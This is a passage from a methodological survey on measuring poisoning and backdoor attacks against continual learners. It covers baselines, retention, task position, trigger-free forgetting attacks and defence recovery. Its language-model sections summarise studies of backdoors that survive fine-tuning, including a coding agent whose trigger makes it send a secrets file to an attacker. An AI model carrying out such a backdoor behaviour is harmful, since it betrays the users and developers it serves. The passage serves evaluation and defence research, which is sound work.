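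They checked for this by adding the triggers to images and showing them to clean learners. With the usual training loss, which rewards the search for raising the target class's score far above all the others, these were the results for a prompt-based learner called DualPrompt:

| Number of tasks | ASR on the clean learner, usual loss | ASR on the clean learner, changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.18% | 0.00% |
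| 10 | 42.85% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 96.93% | 0.00% |

The changed loss scores the target class on its own instead of comparing it with the others. With this loss, the triggers had no effect on clean learners but still worked on poisoned ones. In the 20-task sequence, the poisoned DualPrompt learner had an ASR of 96.17%, slightly below the 96.93% that the other trigger achieved without poisoning, so ASR alone would not reveal which learner contained a backdoor.

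Comparison with an unpoisoned model is especially important for claims that a backdoor persists. If a trigger works on any model, poisoned or not, later training has no backdoor to erase, and a steady attack success rate over 20 tasks doesn't show that the model has retained anything. The unpoisoned model should also be trained on the same task sequence and tested the same way at every stage, because its response to the trigger can change as it learns and forgets.

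Subtracting this baseline gives a corrected retention:

corrected retention = (final ASR − final baseline) / (initial ASR − initial baseline)

Suppose that in a two-class task, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 0.90 to 0.54, while the unpoisoned model's rate rises from 0.10 to 0.50 because it has forgotten the task and is guessing. Ordinary retention is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. Corrected retention, which subtracts the unpoisoned model's rate from each ASR, is 0.04 / 0.80, or 0.05, so the backdoor has almost disappeared. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* uses a similar correction, subtracting the baseline model's ordinary errors before calculating ASR at each stage.

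### Language models fine-tuned in stages

Developers often fine-tune a language model that someone else trained, which means training it further on their own tasks. If the supplier planted a backdoor, each round of fine-tuning could erase it. This differs from learning a sequence of image classes, but researchers can still measure ASR and clean performance after every stage.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small language models to refuse to classify a review as positive or negative if it contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, as a user might to remove a backdoor, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives their results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in percent except for retention. The last two columns show accuracy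 after all the fine-tuning.

| Attack | ASR at release | ASR after clean reviews | ASR after code and maths | Retention | Review accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 93.64 | 58.91 |
| BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 96.00 | 54.21 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 | 0.17 | 94.92 | 55.19 |
| BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 | 0.98 | 93.95 | 54.20 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 87.79 | 41.00 |

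BadEdit works only about half the time, but its retention is almost perfect because it worked no better at the start. BadNet-CE seemed nearly gone after the clean reviews but partly returned during later training, so a low ASR partway through a sequence doesn't guarantee a low ASR at the end.

Cui and colleagues designed the P-Trojan attack to last. They say it preserves accuracy on clean tasks, but this model scored 17.9 points lower in mathematics and 5.9 points lower on reviews than the one without a backdoor. Their two other models showed no such loss in mathematics. They optimised P-Trojan's trigger on a model, much as Nguyen and colleagues' attacker did, but their table omits the unpoisoned models' ASR. They could have checked how often an unpoisoned model answers a review with that exact refusal, though it would probably be rare.

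In this experiment, the methods that helped the model retain the old task also helped the backdoor survive. Without clean reviews mixed into the later training, P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67% and review accuracy to 80.83%. With them, ASR stayed at 100% and review accuracy was 87.79%. Freezing part of the network also kept ASR at 100% and raised review accuracy to 94.95%, but accuracy on programming problems was only 9.80%, compared with about 46% for the other two approaches.

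A backdoor's retention also depends on the later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repair software by running commands. A trigger in the code made them run a command that sent a file of secrets to the attacker. The developer then trained the models on examples of successful repairs, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for good repairs of their own. The table's last two columns show the share of 300 software problems that each model solved.

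| Model size (parameters) | ASR at release | ASR after repair examples | ASR after reinforcement learning | Problems solved at release | Problems solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

Nearly all of the loss in ASR happened in the first stage. Reinforcement learning changed ASR by at most one point, which is one input, since each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs. Retention would therefore be close to 1 if measured from after the repair examples, but 0.20 or less if measured from release.

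The largest model's results also show why the table should include clean performance from before the attack. The model solved 33.7% of the problems before the attacker planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, so comparing only the released and final models would miss most of the damage.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model for longer. About 3,100 more updates on the same repair examples lowered its ASR only from 20% to 17%, but a similar amount of training on new examples lowered it to 2%. In another test, which used an earlier division of the data where the attacker's and developer's sets partly overlapped, the smallest model still had an ASR of 49% after training on the repair examples, instead of 8%. They also adapted P-Trojan to the 7-billion-parameter model under that earlier division. Its ASR after the same stage was 52%, far from the near-perfect retention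 in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

Retention can exceed 1. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain language models, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands. ASR was low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the request format, and the backdoor appeared once they had. For the largest model and the more effective of two triggers, ASR was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Dividing the final ASR by the low initial one would suggest that clean training greatly strengthened the backdoor, but it may only have taught the model how to act on it.

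Their ASR also counts a prompt as a success if the model runs the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. This suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it can hide a weakening backdoor. For example, if every prompt had the same chance of success and that chance fell from 20% to 10% per attempt, the 32-attempt ASR would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%. Retention would be 0.50 for single attempts but 0.97 for 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also report single-attempt results.

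They also ran controls that many of the other experiments lack. Unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. Poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the prompt contained no trigger. The second control is needed because a model that ran the command on every input would have a perfect ASR without responding to the trigger. After the final stage, the largest poisoned models chose the right first word of a command on 67.2% of clean requests, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model.

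## Are earlier tasks easier to damage than later ones?

Published experiments do not show that earlier tasks are generally easier or harder to damage than later ones. A task's place in the sequence may affect how badly an attack damages it, because training on later tasks can erase a backdoor, preserve it or partly restore it. Results differ with the type of attack, the learning method and whether the target task comes before or after the poisoned one. Few experiments change only a task's position.

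### Age, distance and direction

Suppose an attacker poisons task 5 of the CIFAR-10 sequence, and task 1 (aeroplanes and cars) ends up losing more accuracy than task 4 (frogs and horses). This doesn't show that older tasks are more vulnerable. The model may have forgotten more of task 1 even without an attack. Task 1 was also followed by four tasks and task 4 by only one, so they differ in both the amount of later training and the distance from the poisoned data. Accuracy on aeroplanes and cars might also be easier to reduce than accuracy on frogs and horses, wherever they appear in the sequence.

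Three of these quantities depend on each other:

k − j = (p − j) + (k − p)

In this equation, j is the target task, p is the poisoned task and k is the last task before the test. The left side is the target's age. On the right, p − j is the target's distance from the poisoned task (negative if the target comes later), and k − p is the number of tasks the model has learned since the poisoning. Changing one of these three terms changes at least one other, so no single comparison can isolate the effect of any of them.

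An evaluator can learn more by poisoning a different task in each run, testing every run after the last task and recording the damage to every task. Damage is the accuracy of an unattacked run minus the accuracy of the attacked run on the same test inputs, which carry the trigger if the attack is a backdoor. Each pair of runs should share a random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Otherwise, part of the difference could be due to chance. Repeating the pairs with several seeds shows how much the damage varies.

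The values below are made up. They give the damage in percentage points after the last of four tasks.

| Poisoned task | Damage to task 1 | Damage to task 2 | Damage to task 3 | Damage to task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Task 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Task 4 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Each row fixes the testing time and varies the target, while each column fixes the target and varies the distance. In this example, damage depends only on distance. But an evaluator who poisoned only task 4 would conclude that later tasks are easier to damage, and one who poisoned only task 1 would conclude the opposite. Averaging each column doesn't solve the problem. The averages are 60, 70, 70 and 60, so the middle tasks look most vulnerable, but only because they are closer to the other tasks.

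Retraining with the classes in a different order separates the effect of a task's position from the effect of its content. Reporting clean accuracy beside the damage shows how much accuracy the attack could have removed. The same grid can also show recovery by task position once a defence is in use.

Many experiments cover only part of such a grid. Li and colleagues let their attacker poison only the first task and left out rival attacks that need access to later tasks. Lin and colleagues poisoned every task in the same run, so we cannot tell from their results which poisoned task caused which damage.

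### Backdoors that spread to other tasks

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared poisoning the first task with poisoning the last. They tested 11 learners, mostly on permuted MNIST with ten tasks. The attacker put a small checkerboard trigger in the corner of a random 5% of the poisoned task's images and labelled them all as that task's first class. After training, the researchers measured the accuracy of attacked and unattacked models on clean and triggered images from all ten tasks. They ran each experiment with the same three seeds.

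The backdoor worked on tasks whose data the attacker had never touched, both before and after the poisoned one. This happened in the class-incremental setting and in the domain-incremental setting, where every task uses the same labels and the model is not told which task an input comes from. Triggered accuracy on the poisoned task itself fell to nearly zero. With DGR, which replays generated images, the damage to the other tasks depended on direction:

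- When the attacker poisoned task 1, triggered accuracy on all nine later tasks fell to nearly zero.
- When the attacker poisoned task 10, triggered accuracy on the nine earlier tasks fell by only about 30%.

Distance cannot explain this difference. Task 10 is nine tasks away from task 1, yet poisoning task 1 damaged it almost completely.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effect depends on when it is introduced during training. If it comes last, the model has already learned to recognise the earlier digits by their shapes, and its protection against forgetting preserves that knowledge. A model that sees the trigger first already relies on it while learning the later tasks.

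Another explanation is that DGR's image generator can reproduce the trigger during later tasks. In a test on split MNIST, the attacker poisoned only the task with the digits 0 and 1, but the generator later produced 2s and 3s with the trigger as well. A backdoor planted at task 1 can therefore re-enter the training data at every later task, while one planted at task 10, the last task, cannot. Comparing early and late attacks thus changes both the direction in which the backdoor spreads and the number of times the model sees the trigger.

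The pattern varied by learner and dataset. In the task-incremental setting, the backdoor also spread in the other learners Zhong and colleagues tested, except XdG, which uses parts of the network that overlap little for different tasks. The backdoor spread less strongly on split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect the models forgot the backdoor along with everything else, but these models also performed poorly without an attack, so they had less accuracy to lose.

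Poisoning without a trigger can have the opposite pattern. Pawlak and colleagues found that simple corruptions of one task mainly lowered accuracy on the tasks learned before it.

An attacker can also spread the poison over several tasks. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in tasks 2, 5 and 8, the damage was similar to or greater than when they poisoned 5% of a single task. Every task was then within two tasks of a poisoned one, and every task except the first was either poisoned or came after a poisoned task.

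### Moving the start of the attack

Guo and colleagues started their latent backdoor attack at different tasks, using ResNet18 and two learning methods. On split MNIST they tried starting at each of the five tasks, and with EWC on permuted MNIST they tried tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Sequence | Method | Range of ASR | Average fall in ASR per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | EWC | 0.89–0.99 | under 2% |
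| Split MNIST | A-GEM | 0.94–0.98 | under 0.8% |
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 0.81–0.97 | under 1.4% |
| Permuted MNIST | A-GEM | 0.89–0.93 | 0.8% |

The paper's text writes the ASR ranges with percent signs, such as "0.89% to 0.99%", but its results tables give ASR as a fraction, so this range is almost certainly 89% to 99%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the starting task does not significantly affect how well the attack works or how long it lasts. The ASR was high whichever task they started at, but each range combines all the starting tasks with all the later stages, so it could hide a consistent difference between early and late starts. With EWC on permuted MNIST, a backdoor planted at task 1 could lose almost 13 points over the nine later tasks at the stated rate, which is most of the 16-point range. On split MNIST, the ranges also include backdoors planted at the last task, after which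 there was no more training.

Clean accuracy may be more sensitive to the starting task. Guo and colleagues report that it stayed above 83% with EWC on split MNIST. The same network averaged 100% without an attack and 92% when they planted the backdoor at task 1. If accuracy fell close to 83% in some run, that run lost far more at some stage than the 92% average suggests. Guo and colleagues do not say which starting task produced the lowest accuracy.

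This experiment varies which task the attacker poisons, but the target may not change with it. If the evaluator tests each backdoor on images from the task where the attacker planted it, the poisoned task and the target change together. If the evaluator tests the newest task or averages over all tasks, the poisoned task can change while the tested tasks stay the same. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't specify which images produced each ASR, so the results show that the attack can start at almost any task, but not whether it does more damage to old tasks or new ones.

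### Changing the target

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) varies the target task while keeping the poisoned task and testing time fixed. The attacker adds faint noise to the training images of task 5 to make the model forget either task 1 or task 2, without using a trigger. The paper tests the attack on EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), another method that penalises changes to important parameters. The table gives the unattacked model's final accuracy on each target task and the percentage points lost under attack, calculated from the paper's results.

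| Sequence | Method | Task 1, no attack (%) | Task 1 loss | Task 2, no attack (%) | Task 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 90.3 | 30.2 | 94.9 | 38.7 |
| Permuted MNIST | SI | 91.0 | 39.1 | 96.1 | 39.9 |
| Split MNIST | EWC | 43.2 | 4.9 | 74.2 | 18.6 |
| Split MNIST | SI | 47.9 | 8.5 | 82.4 | 4.8 |

Task 2 lost more accuracy than task 1 in three of the four rows when the loss is measured in percentage points, but in only two when it is measured as a share of the accuracy without an attack. For SI on permuted MNIST, task 2 lost more points, but task 1 lost a larger share (43.0%, compared with 41.5% for task 2).

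The split MNIST results are even harder to interpret. Both unattacked models scored below 50% on task 1, so the attacker had little accuracy left to remove. When Han and colleagues trained the models with random noise instead of the designed noise, EWC still lost 9.7 points of accuracy on task 2, more than half of the 18.6 points it lost with the designed noise. The two targeted tasks are also adjacent in the sequence, and the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. At most, these results show that whether the earlier or later task is damaged more can change with the method, the dataset and how the loss is expressed.

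### Experiments that always target task 1

Other researchers never vary the task they attack. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, chose task 1 "without any loss of generality", meaning they expected the same result for any other task. They poisoned 1% of the data in each of tasks 2 to 5, using a faint frame around the image as the trigger. At test time they added the frame to every task 1 image except those of the digit 0, the attacker's chosen label.

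They tested five learners on rotated digits in the domain-incremental setting. The attack reduced accuracy on task 1 from 87–97% to 9.7–11.6%. As in their 2022 experiment with rotated digits, the clean 0s account for most of the remaining accuracy. An attack this successful cannot show whether some tasks are more vulnerable than others, because a more vulnerable task would have almost no further accuracy to lose.

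Targeting task 1 also makes the attack possible in its present form. Against generative replay, the attacker hides triggered images from the target task in the data of later tasks, so task 5, the last task, could not be the target. An attacker who already had images from task 5 could plant them in earlier tasks, but that would be a different attack, and the model would later train on clean task 5 images. Umer, Dawson and Polikar's 2020 experiments had the same limitation.

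### Perturbations and the age of a task

Test-time perturbations should make the comparison simpler, since there is no distance from a poisoned task to account for. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) applied three standard perturbation methods to models trained on MNIST and reported that earlier tasks were more vulnerable than recent ones.

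Their tables give only averages over all tasks, so they cannot confirm the claim about older tasks. The evidence for it comes from plots of individual classes and tasks. The table captions are also confusing. They describe the entries as reductions in accuracy, but in the domain-incremental setting the entry for EWC under one untargeted attack is 0.0%. A reduction of 0.0% would mean the attack had no effect, yet the caption cites the results as evidence that the attacks worked. The entries in that table are more likely to be the accuracy that remained.

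Forgetting could account for some of the difference. In the domain-incremental setting, Khan and colleagues used only two tasks, and EWC's average accuracy without an attack was 78.6%. If the model scored close to 100% on the recent task, it scored only about 57% on the old one. In the task-incremental setting, EWC averaged 98.5% over five tasks, so accuracy on each task must have been at least 92.5%, and forgetting can explain much less of the difference.

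Differences between the digits could still explain a difference in vulnerability between tasks. Split MNIST normally presents the digits in the same order, and Khan and colleagues do not report training with that order reversed. Reversing it would show whether the vulnerability comes from being learned first or from the digits. Testing one task with the same perturbation budget after every later training stage would show whether it becomes more vulnerable as the model learns more tasks.

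## How is damage measured when the attack has no trigger?

Some attackers only want a model to forget what it has learned or to stop it from learning more. Their attacks lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so there is no ASR to calculate, and evaluators measure the harm by clean accuracy instead. But continual learners also lose accuracy without an attack, so evaluators have to separate that loss from the loss the attack causes.

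### Subtracting a clean run

As with backdoors, the evaluator compares a poisoned run with a clean run that differs only in the poison. After the last task T, the damage to task j is:

damage(j) = clean a(T, j) − poisoned a(T, j)

In a made-up example, accuracy on task 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.60 in the poisoned run, so forgetting is 0.35. If accuracy in the clean run falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the model would have lost 0.20 without the attack, and the damage is only 0.15. Attributing all of the forgetting to the attack would more than double the estimated damage.

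If the model learns task j after the poisoned task, the attack can do harm in two ways. The model may learn the task less well, or it may forget more of it afterwards:

damage(j) = [clean a(j, j) − poisoned a(j, j)] + extra forgetting

Extra forgetting is the accuracy lost between stage j and stage T in the poisoned run, minus the same loss in the clean run. Suppose a clean model learns a task to 0.90 and ends at 0.80, while a poisoned one learns it to 0.70 and ends at 0.65. The damage is 0.15, the sum of a learning loss of 0.20 and an extra forgetting of −0.05. The extra forgetting is negative because the poisoned model forgets less than the clean one.

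A developer under attack usually can't calculate the damage, because that requires a clean copy of the poisoned data. Holding back some of the new images for testing doesn't solve this, since the attacker may have altered those too. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, models scored reasonably well on held-back images from the poisoned task but much worse on clean ones.

### Corrupting the images of one task

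The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments supplies the data for one task and has no access to the model or to any other task. Much of the earlier work assumed more, such as control over several tasks or a copy of the model. This attacker cannot design noise to suit the model, so they apply standard image corruptions and leave the labels correct. The corruptions take four forms:

- blur on every class in the task
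- blur on half of the classes (one of the two, on CIFAR-10)
- five different corruptions spread over all the classes
- five different corruptions spread over half of the classes

The five corruptions are blur, random noise, low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into six tasks, with 50 classes in the first and ten in each of the others, and poisoned task 4. The clean LwF run ended with an accuracy of 30.6% on tasks 1 to 3, 61.7% on task 4 and 69.7% on tasks 5 and 6. The table gives the damage in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Two of the figures for tasks 1 to 3 (13.3 and 3.5) are back-calculated from the six-task averages.

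| Corruption of task 4 | Tasks 1 to 3 | Task 4 | Tasks 5 and 6 | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, all ten classes | 13.3 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Blur, five classes | 7.1 | 17.4 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Five corruptions, all ten classes | 3.2 | 33.0 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Five corruptions, five classes | 3.5 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The six-task averages for the top three rows are within 1.4 points of each other, but the attacks spread their damage differently across tasks. Blurring all ten classes mostly damaged old tasks and hardly affected new ones. Blurring five classes lowered accuracy on old and new tasks by about the same number of points, which was a larger share of the old tasks' accuracy (23%, compared with 11% for the new ones). Mixing five corruptions across all ten classes mostly damaged the poisoned task itself. The average also weights every task equally, so task 1 counts for only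 a sixth of it despite having 50 classes.

The model's errors on CIFAR-10 suggest why blurring only some of the classes harms the others. After the attacker blurred the deer in task 3 and left the dogs sharp, the final model almost never predicted "deer" and predicted "dog" far too often, including for images from other tasks. It had apparently learned to use sharpness as a sign of a dog, and every clean test image is sharp.

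The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Corrupting 80% of the images in half the classes did much less harm than corrupting all of them, and the mildest corruption had almost no effect on other tasks. By contrast, the backdoors that Umer and Polikar planted required poisoning only 1% of a task's data.

### Spread and total loss in joint training

In joint training, where a network learns all the classes at once, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes on CIFAR-100, as it had on CIFAR-10. Blurring all ten classes of task 4 cut accuracy on them by 70.3 points, to 1.0%. Accuracy on the other 90 classes rose slightly, and none of the four forms of corruption lowered it by more than about 0.1 points.

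Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. That is true of the spread to other tasks, but not always of the total loss:

| Corruption | Dataset | Average loss, joint training | Average loss, LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, all classes of one task | CIFAR-10 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| Blur, half the classes of one task | CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
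| Blur, all classes of one task | CIFAR-100 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Blur, half the classes of one task | CIFAR-100 | 5.5 | 8.9 |

When the attacker blurred every class in a task, the jointly trained network lost more accuracy overall than the continual learner. This is probably because only the poisoned classes were blurred, so the jointly trained network learned to recognise them by their blur and failed on sharp test images. A network that sees the poisoned task on its own can't use blur to tell the classes apart, because all of them are blurred. An evaluator who compared only average accuracy would conclude that the attack was worse in joint training, and would miss the damage to other tasks in the continual learner.

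A replay buffer limits how far the damage spreads if its stored images are clean, but an attacker may be able to reach those too. Perla, Hossain and colleagues designed an attack on the stored images and reported significant vulnerabilities in a range of replay methods (*Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, 2025).

### When the clean run has little to lose

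Pawlak and colleagues' results for EWC look much milder. Blurring both classes of task 3 on CIFAR-10 left average accuracy at 18.6%, slightly above the clean run's 18.2%. But the clean model had already forgotten nearly everything, scoring 11.6% on tasks 1 and 2, barely above chance, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

The time of testing matters for the same reason. On CIFAR-100, just after the poisoned task, EWC's accuracy on tasks 1 to 3 was 27.8% in the clean run and 12.6 points lower under one of the four forms of corruption. By the end of training, the clean run had fallen to 17.8%, and all four poisoned runs were within about a point of it. The attack made the model forget sooner what later training would have erased anyway, so whether it counts as harm depends on whether anyone used the model before training ended.

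Accuracy on the poisoned task can improve while accuracy on earlier tasks falls. Just after EWC trained on task 3 of CIFAR-10 with one class blurred, its accuracy on clean images from that task was 40.6%, compared with 34.3% in the clean run. Its accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 was 6.3%, compared with 22.2% in the clean run.

### Old knowledge and new learning

A developer can shift the damage from new tasks to old ones by changing how strongly the method protects old knowledge. Pawlak and colleagues varied the weight of LwF's penalty on CIFAR-100, with half of the classes in task 4 blurred:

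| Weight of the penalty | Damage to earlier tasks | Damage to later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The average damage over the five unpoisoned tasks is almost the same in both cases, at 6.9 and 7.2 points. With the stronger penalty, the clean model remembers more of its old tasks, so it can forget more under attack. In the extreme case, a model that never changes is immune to poisoned training data, but it also learns nothing new.

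Damage to later tasks, as measured here, still combines loss of learning with forgetting. Task 6 came after task 5, so task 5's final accuracy includes some forgetting. Only task 6, the last task, isolates the loss of learning, but the published averages combine both tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest that blurring half of the classes harms later learning more than blurring all of them, because the model learns to rely on a false cue. Their LwF results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. But on Tiny ImageNet, where the poisoned task had 20 classes, blurring all of them lowered performance on later tasks by 7.3 points, while blurring half lowered it by 3.9. The false cue may still explain part of the damage, but this explanation does not predict which attack will be worse on a new dataset.

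### Attacks that aim at one earlier task

Earlier researchers mostly studied attackers who knew more and wanted the model to forget a particular task. In 2022, for example, Han and colleagues added noise to task 5. Their attacker had the data for every task and a copy of the model, and trained a second network to produce the noise. With EWC on permuted MNIST, the noise lowered average accuracy over the five tasks by only 6.8 points, but it lowered accuracy on task 1 by 30.2. Random noise lowered accuracy on task 1 by 3.7 points, so the design of the noise accounts for about 26.5 of the 30.2 points.

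Target-task accuracy doesn't measure the attack's effect on the other tasks. Han and colleagues reported the final accuracy of all five tasks and judged that the non-target tasks stayed within a reasonable range. That judgment is hard to accept for split MNIST, which they call less stable. These are their results, in percent, for SI when the attacker targeted task 1. The average and the damage are calculated from them.

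| | Task 1 (target) | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 47.90 | 82.42 | 30.10 | 97.28 | 95.31 | 70.60 |
| Poisoned run | 39.39 | 80.95 | 42.42 | 84.54 | 95.76 | 68.61 |
| Damage | 8.51 | 1.47 | −12.32 | 12.74 | −0.45 | 1.99 |

Task 4 lost more accuracy than the target did, and task 3 gained nearly as much as task 4 lost. Han and colleagues attribute such effects to the similar shapes of some digits, such as 3 and 8. The average shows little of this because the gain on task 3 cancels most of the losses.

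For permuted MNIST with EWC, backward transfer excluding the target task was −0.0129 in the clean run and −0.0195 under attack. This version measures how well the attacker spared the other tasks, so on its own it would make an attack that lowered accuracy on the target task by 30 points look almost harmless.

*Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) describes a different attack on an earlier task. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled images from the current task, so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same harmful direction as training on mislabelled images of the earlier task would. In one sequence, the model learned handwritten digits, then items of clothing, then handwritten characters. With 15% of the data in the last two tasks poisoned, EWC's accuracy on the digits was 53.3%, compared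 with 66.7% in the clean run. The results for 20% are less reliable. The figures for EWC and another version of it are identical to the second decimal place, including the margins of error, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) extended this attack to generative replay and to attackers who cannot see the model. The attacks always targeted task 1 and poisoned the data for tasks 4 and 5. On split MNIST with DGR, poisoning 1% of the data lowered final accuracy on task 1 from 87.1% to 71.9% when the attacker had full access to the model. Inserting the same share of mislabelled task 1 images lowered it to 22.9%, but such images are easier to detect. On split CIFAR-10, either attack at 1% lowered task 1 accuracy by only 1.4 points.

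Liu and Ditzler report final accuracy for every task, both under attack and in a clean run, with margins of error over ten runs, so readers can calculate the damage directly. The margins matter for the weaker attacks. With EWC on rotated digits, accuracy on task 1 fell from 63.2% in the clean run to 59.7% under the 1% attack, but the margins were 3.3 and 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

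Their results for DGR on the same rotated digits also raise the question of whether the clean and poisoned runs were properly matched. The 1% attack with full access lowered accuracy on task 1 by 5.9 points, but raised it on task 5, one of the poisoned tasks, from 94.5% to 97.0%. The margins of error on task 5 were only about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The altered images may have helped the model learn task 5 at the expense of task 1. Or the poisoned runs may have differed from the clean ones in something besides the poison, in which case the attack did not cause all of the loss on task 1. Final accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right, but accuracy on task 1 just before the attack would help, since it should be the same in both runs.

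### Attacks on everything learned so far

An attacker may also want the model to forget all its earlier tasks. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker the model and the data for the last task, but no data from earlier tasks. The attacker uses the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old images, then designs noise for the new images that makes the model fail on those substitutes. A "reckless" attacker ignores accuracy on the last task, while a "cautious" one tries to preserve it in case the developer is checking.

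They measured harm by backward transfer and accuracy on the last task. The table gives some of their results for ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with the larger of two noise limits. Riemannian Walk is the learning method Chaudhry and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their definition of forgetting.

| Method | Images in the last task | Backward transfer (points) | Accuracy on the last task (%) |
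|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Clean | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| EWC | Random noise | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| EWC | Cautious attack | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| EWC | Reckless attack | −29.1 | 25.5 |
| Riemannian Walk | Clean | −6.0 | 70.1 |
| Riemannian Walk | Random noise | −25.5 | 48.8 |
| Riemannian Walk | Cautious attack | −32.5 | 47.0 |
| Riemannian Walk | Reckless attack | −21.6 | 53.5 |

Here the change in backward transfer equals the average damage to the old tasks. Every run starts from a model that has already learned the first nine tasks, so the accuracy just after learning each of those tasks is the same in every run and cancels out. For EWC, the reckless attack therefore did an average of 29.1 − 5.2 = 23.9 points of damage to each old task. Random noise accounts for 7.0 of those points. This calculation would not work if the attacker poisoned an earlier task, because the poison could also change how well the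 model learned later tasks.

For Riemannian Walk, random noise did more harm than the reckless attack by both measures. Relative to the clean run, the attack did 15.6 points of damage to old tasks and random noise did 19.5, so comparing the attack with the clean run alone would not show whether its design added any harm.

Backward transfer leaves out the last task, so Abbasi and colleagues report that task separately. With EWC, it lost 42.8 points under the reckless attack, more than the old tasks lost on average. Backward transfer is also an average, so it doesn't show how the loss is spread over the nine old tasks. Because the sequence ends with the poisoned task, the experiment does not test whether the model could still learn afterwards.

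*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack whose harm appears only when the model trains on the next task. The attacker gives some training images a false label and a trigger that differs from image to image. While training on the current task, the classifier links the false labels to the triggers and still classifies clean images correctly. The replay generator learns from the same data, but it reproduces the false labels without most of the triggers. During the next task, the classifier trains on these replayed images and learns the wrong labels for ordinary-looking images. The attacker does not need to add a trigger at test time.

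On split MNIST, with false labels on 25% of the images in each task, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100% while accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25%. In the clean run with replay, accuracy stayed high on all tasks. A developer who monitored only the current task would not notice the damage until the data for the old tasks were gone. Nor would they detect the attack by measuring the attack success rate (ASR). In a separate test, Kang and colleagues trained a new classifier on replayed images, and its ASR was zero.

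Most of these results are accuracy curves for each task, which show when the forgetting happens but make the damage hard to compare across datasets. Under attack, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0% on split CIFAR-10 and 25% on split MNIST. But even without the attack, replay protected the CIFAR-10 model less well, so there was less accuracy for the attack to remove.

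## How is recovery measured once a defence is added?

A defence can restore accuracy that an attack removed, but it can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. To separate the two effects, evaluators need four runs: no attack or defence, attack only, defence only, and both. All four should use the same task order, random seeds and test images. The accuracies below are made up.

| | No defence | Defence |
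|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 (clean) | 0.90 |
| Attack | 0.45 (attacked) | 0.80 (defended) |

Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores:

recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked) = (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 70%

The defence's cost is the clean accuracy it loses when there is no attack:

cost = clean − defended without attack = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

The defended model under attack is still 15 points less accurate than the clean one. The defence itself causes five points of that loss, and the attack causes the other ten (0.90 − 0.80). Without the fourth run, an evaluator could not separate the two. Because of the loss from the defence, accuracy would reach only 0.90 even if the attack were blocked completely, a recovery of 90%.

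Measuring recovery from test-time perturbations requires only two training runs, one with a defence such as adversarial training and one without, because the attack changes only the test inputs.

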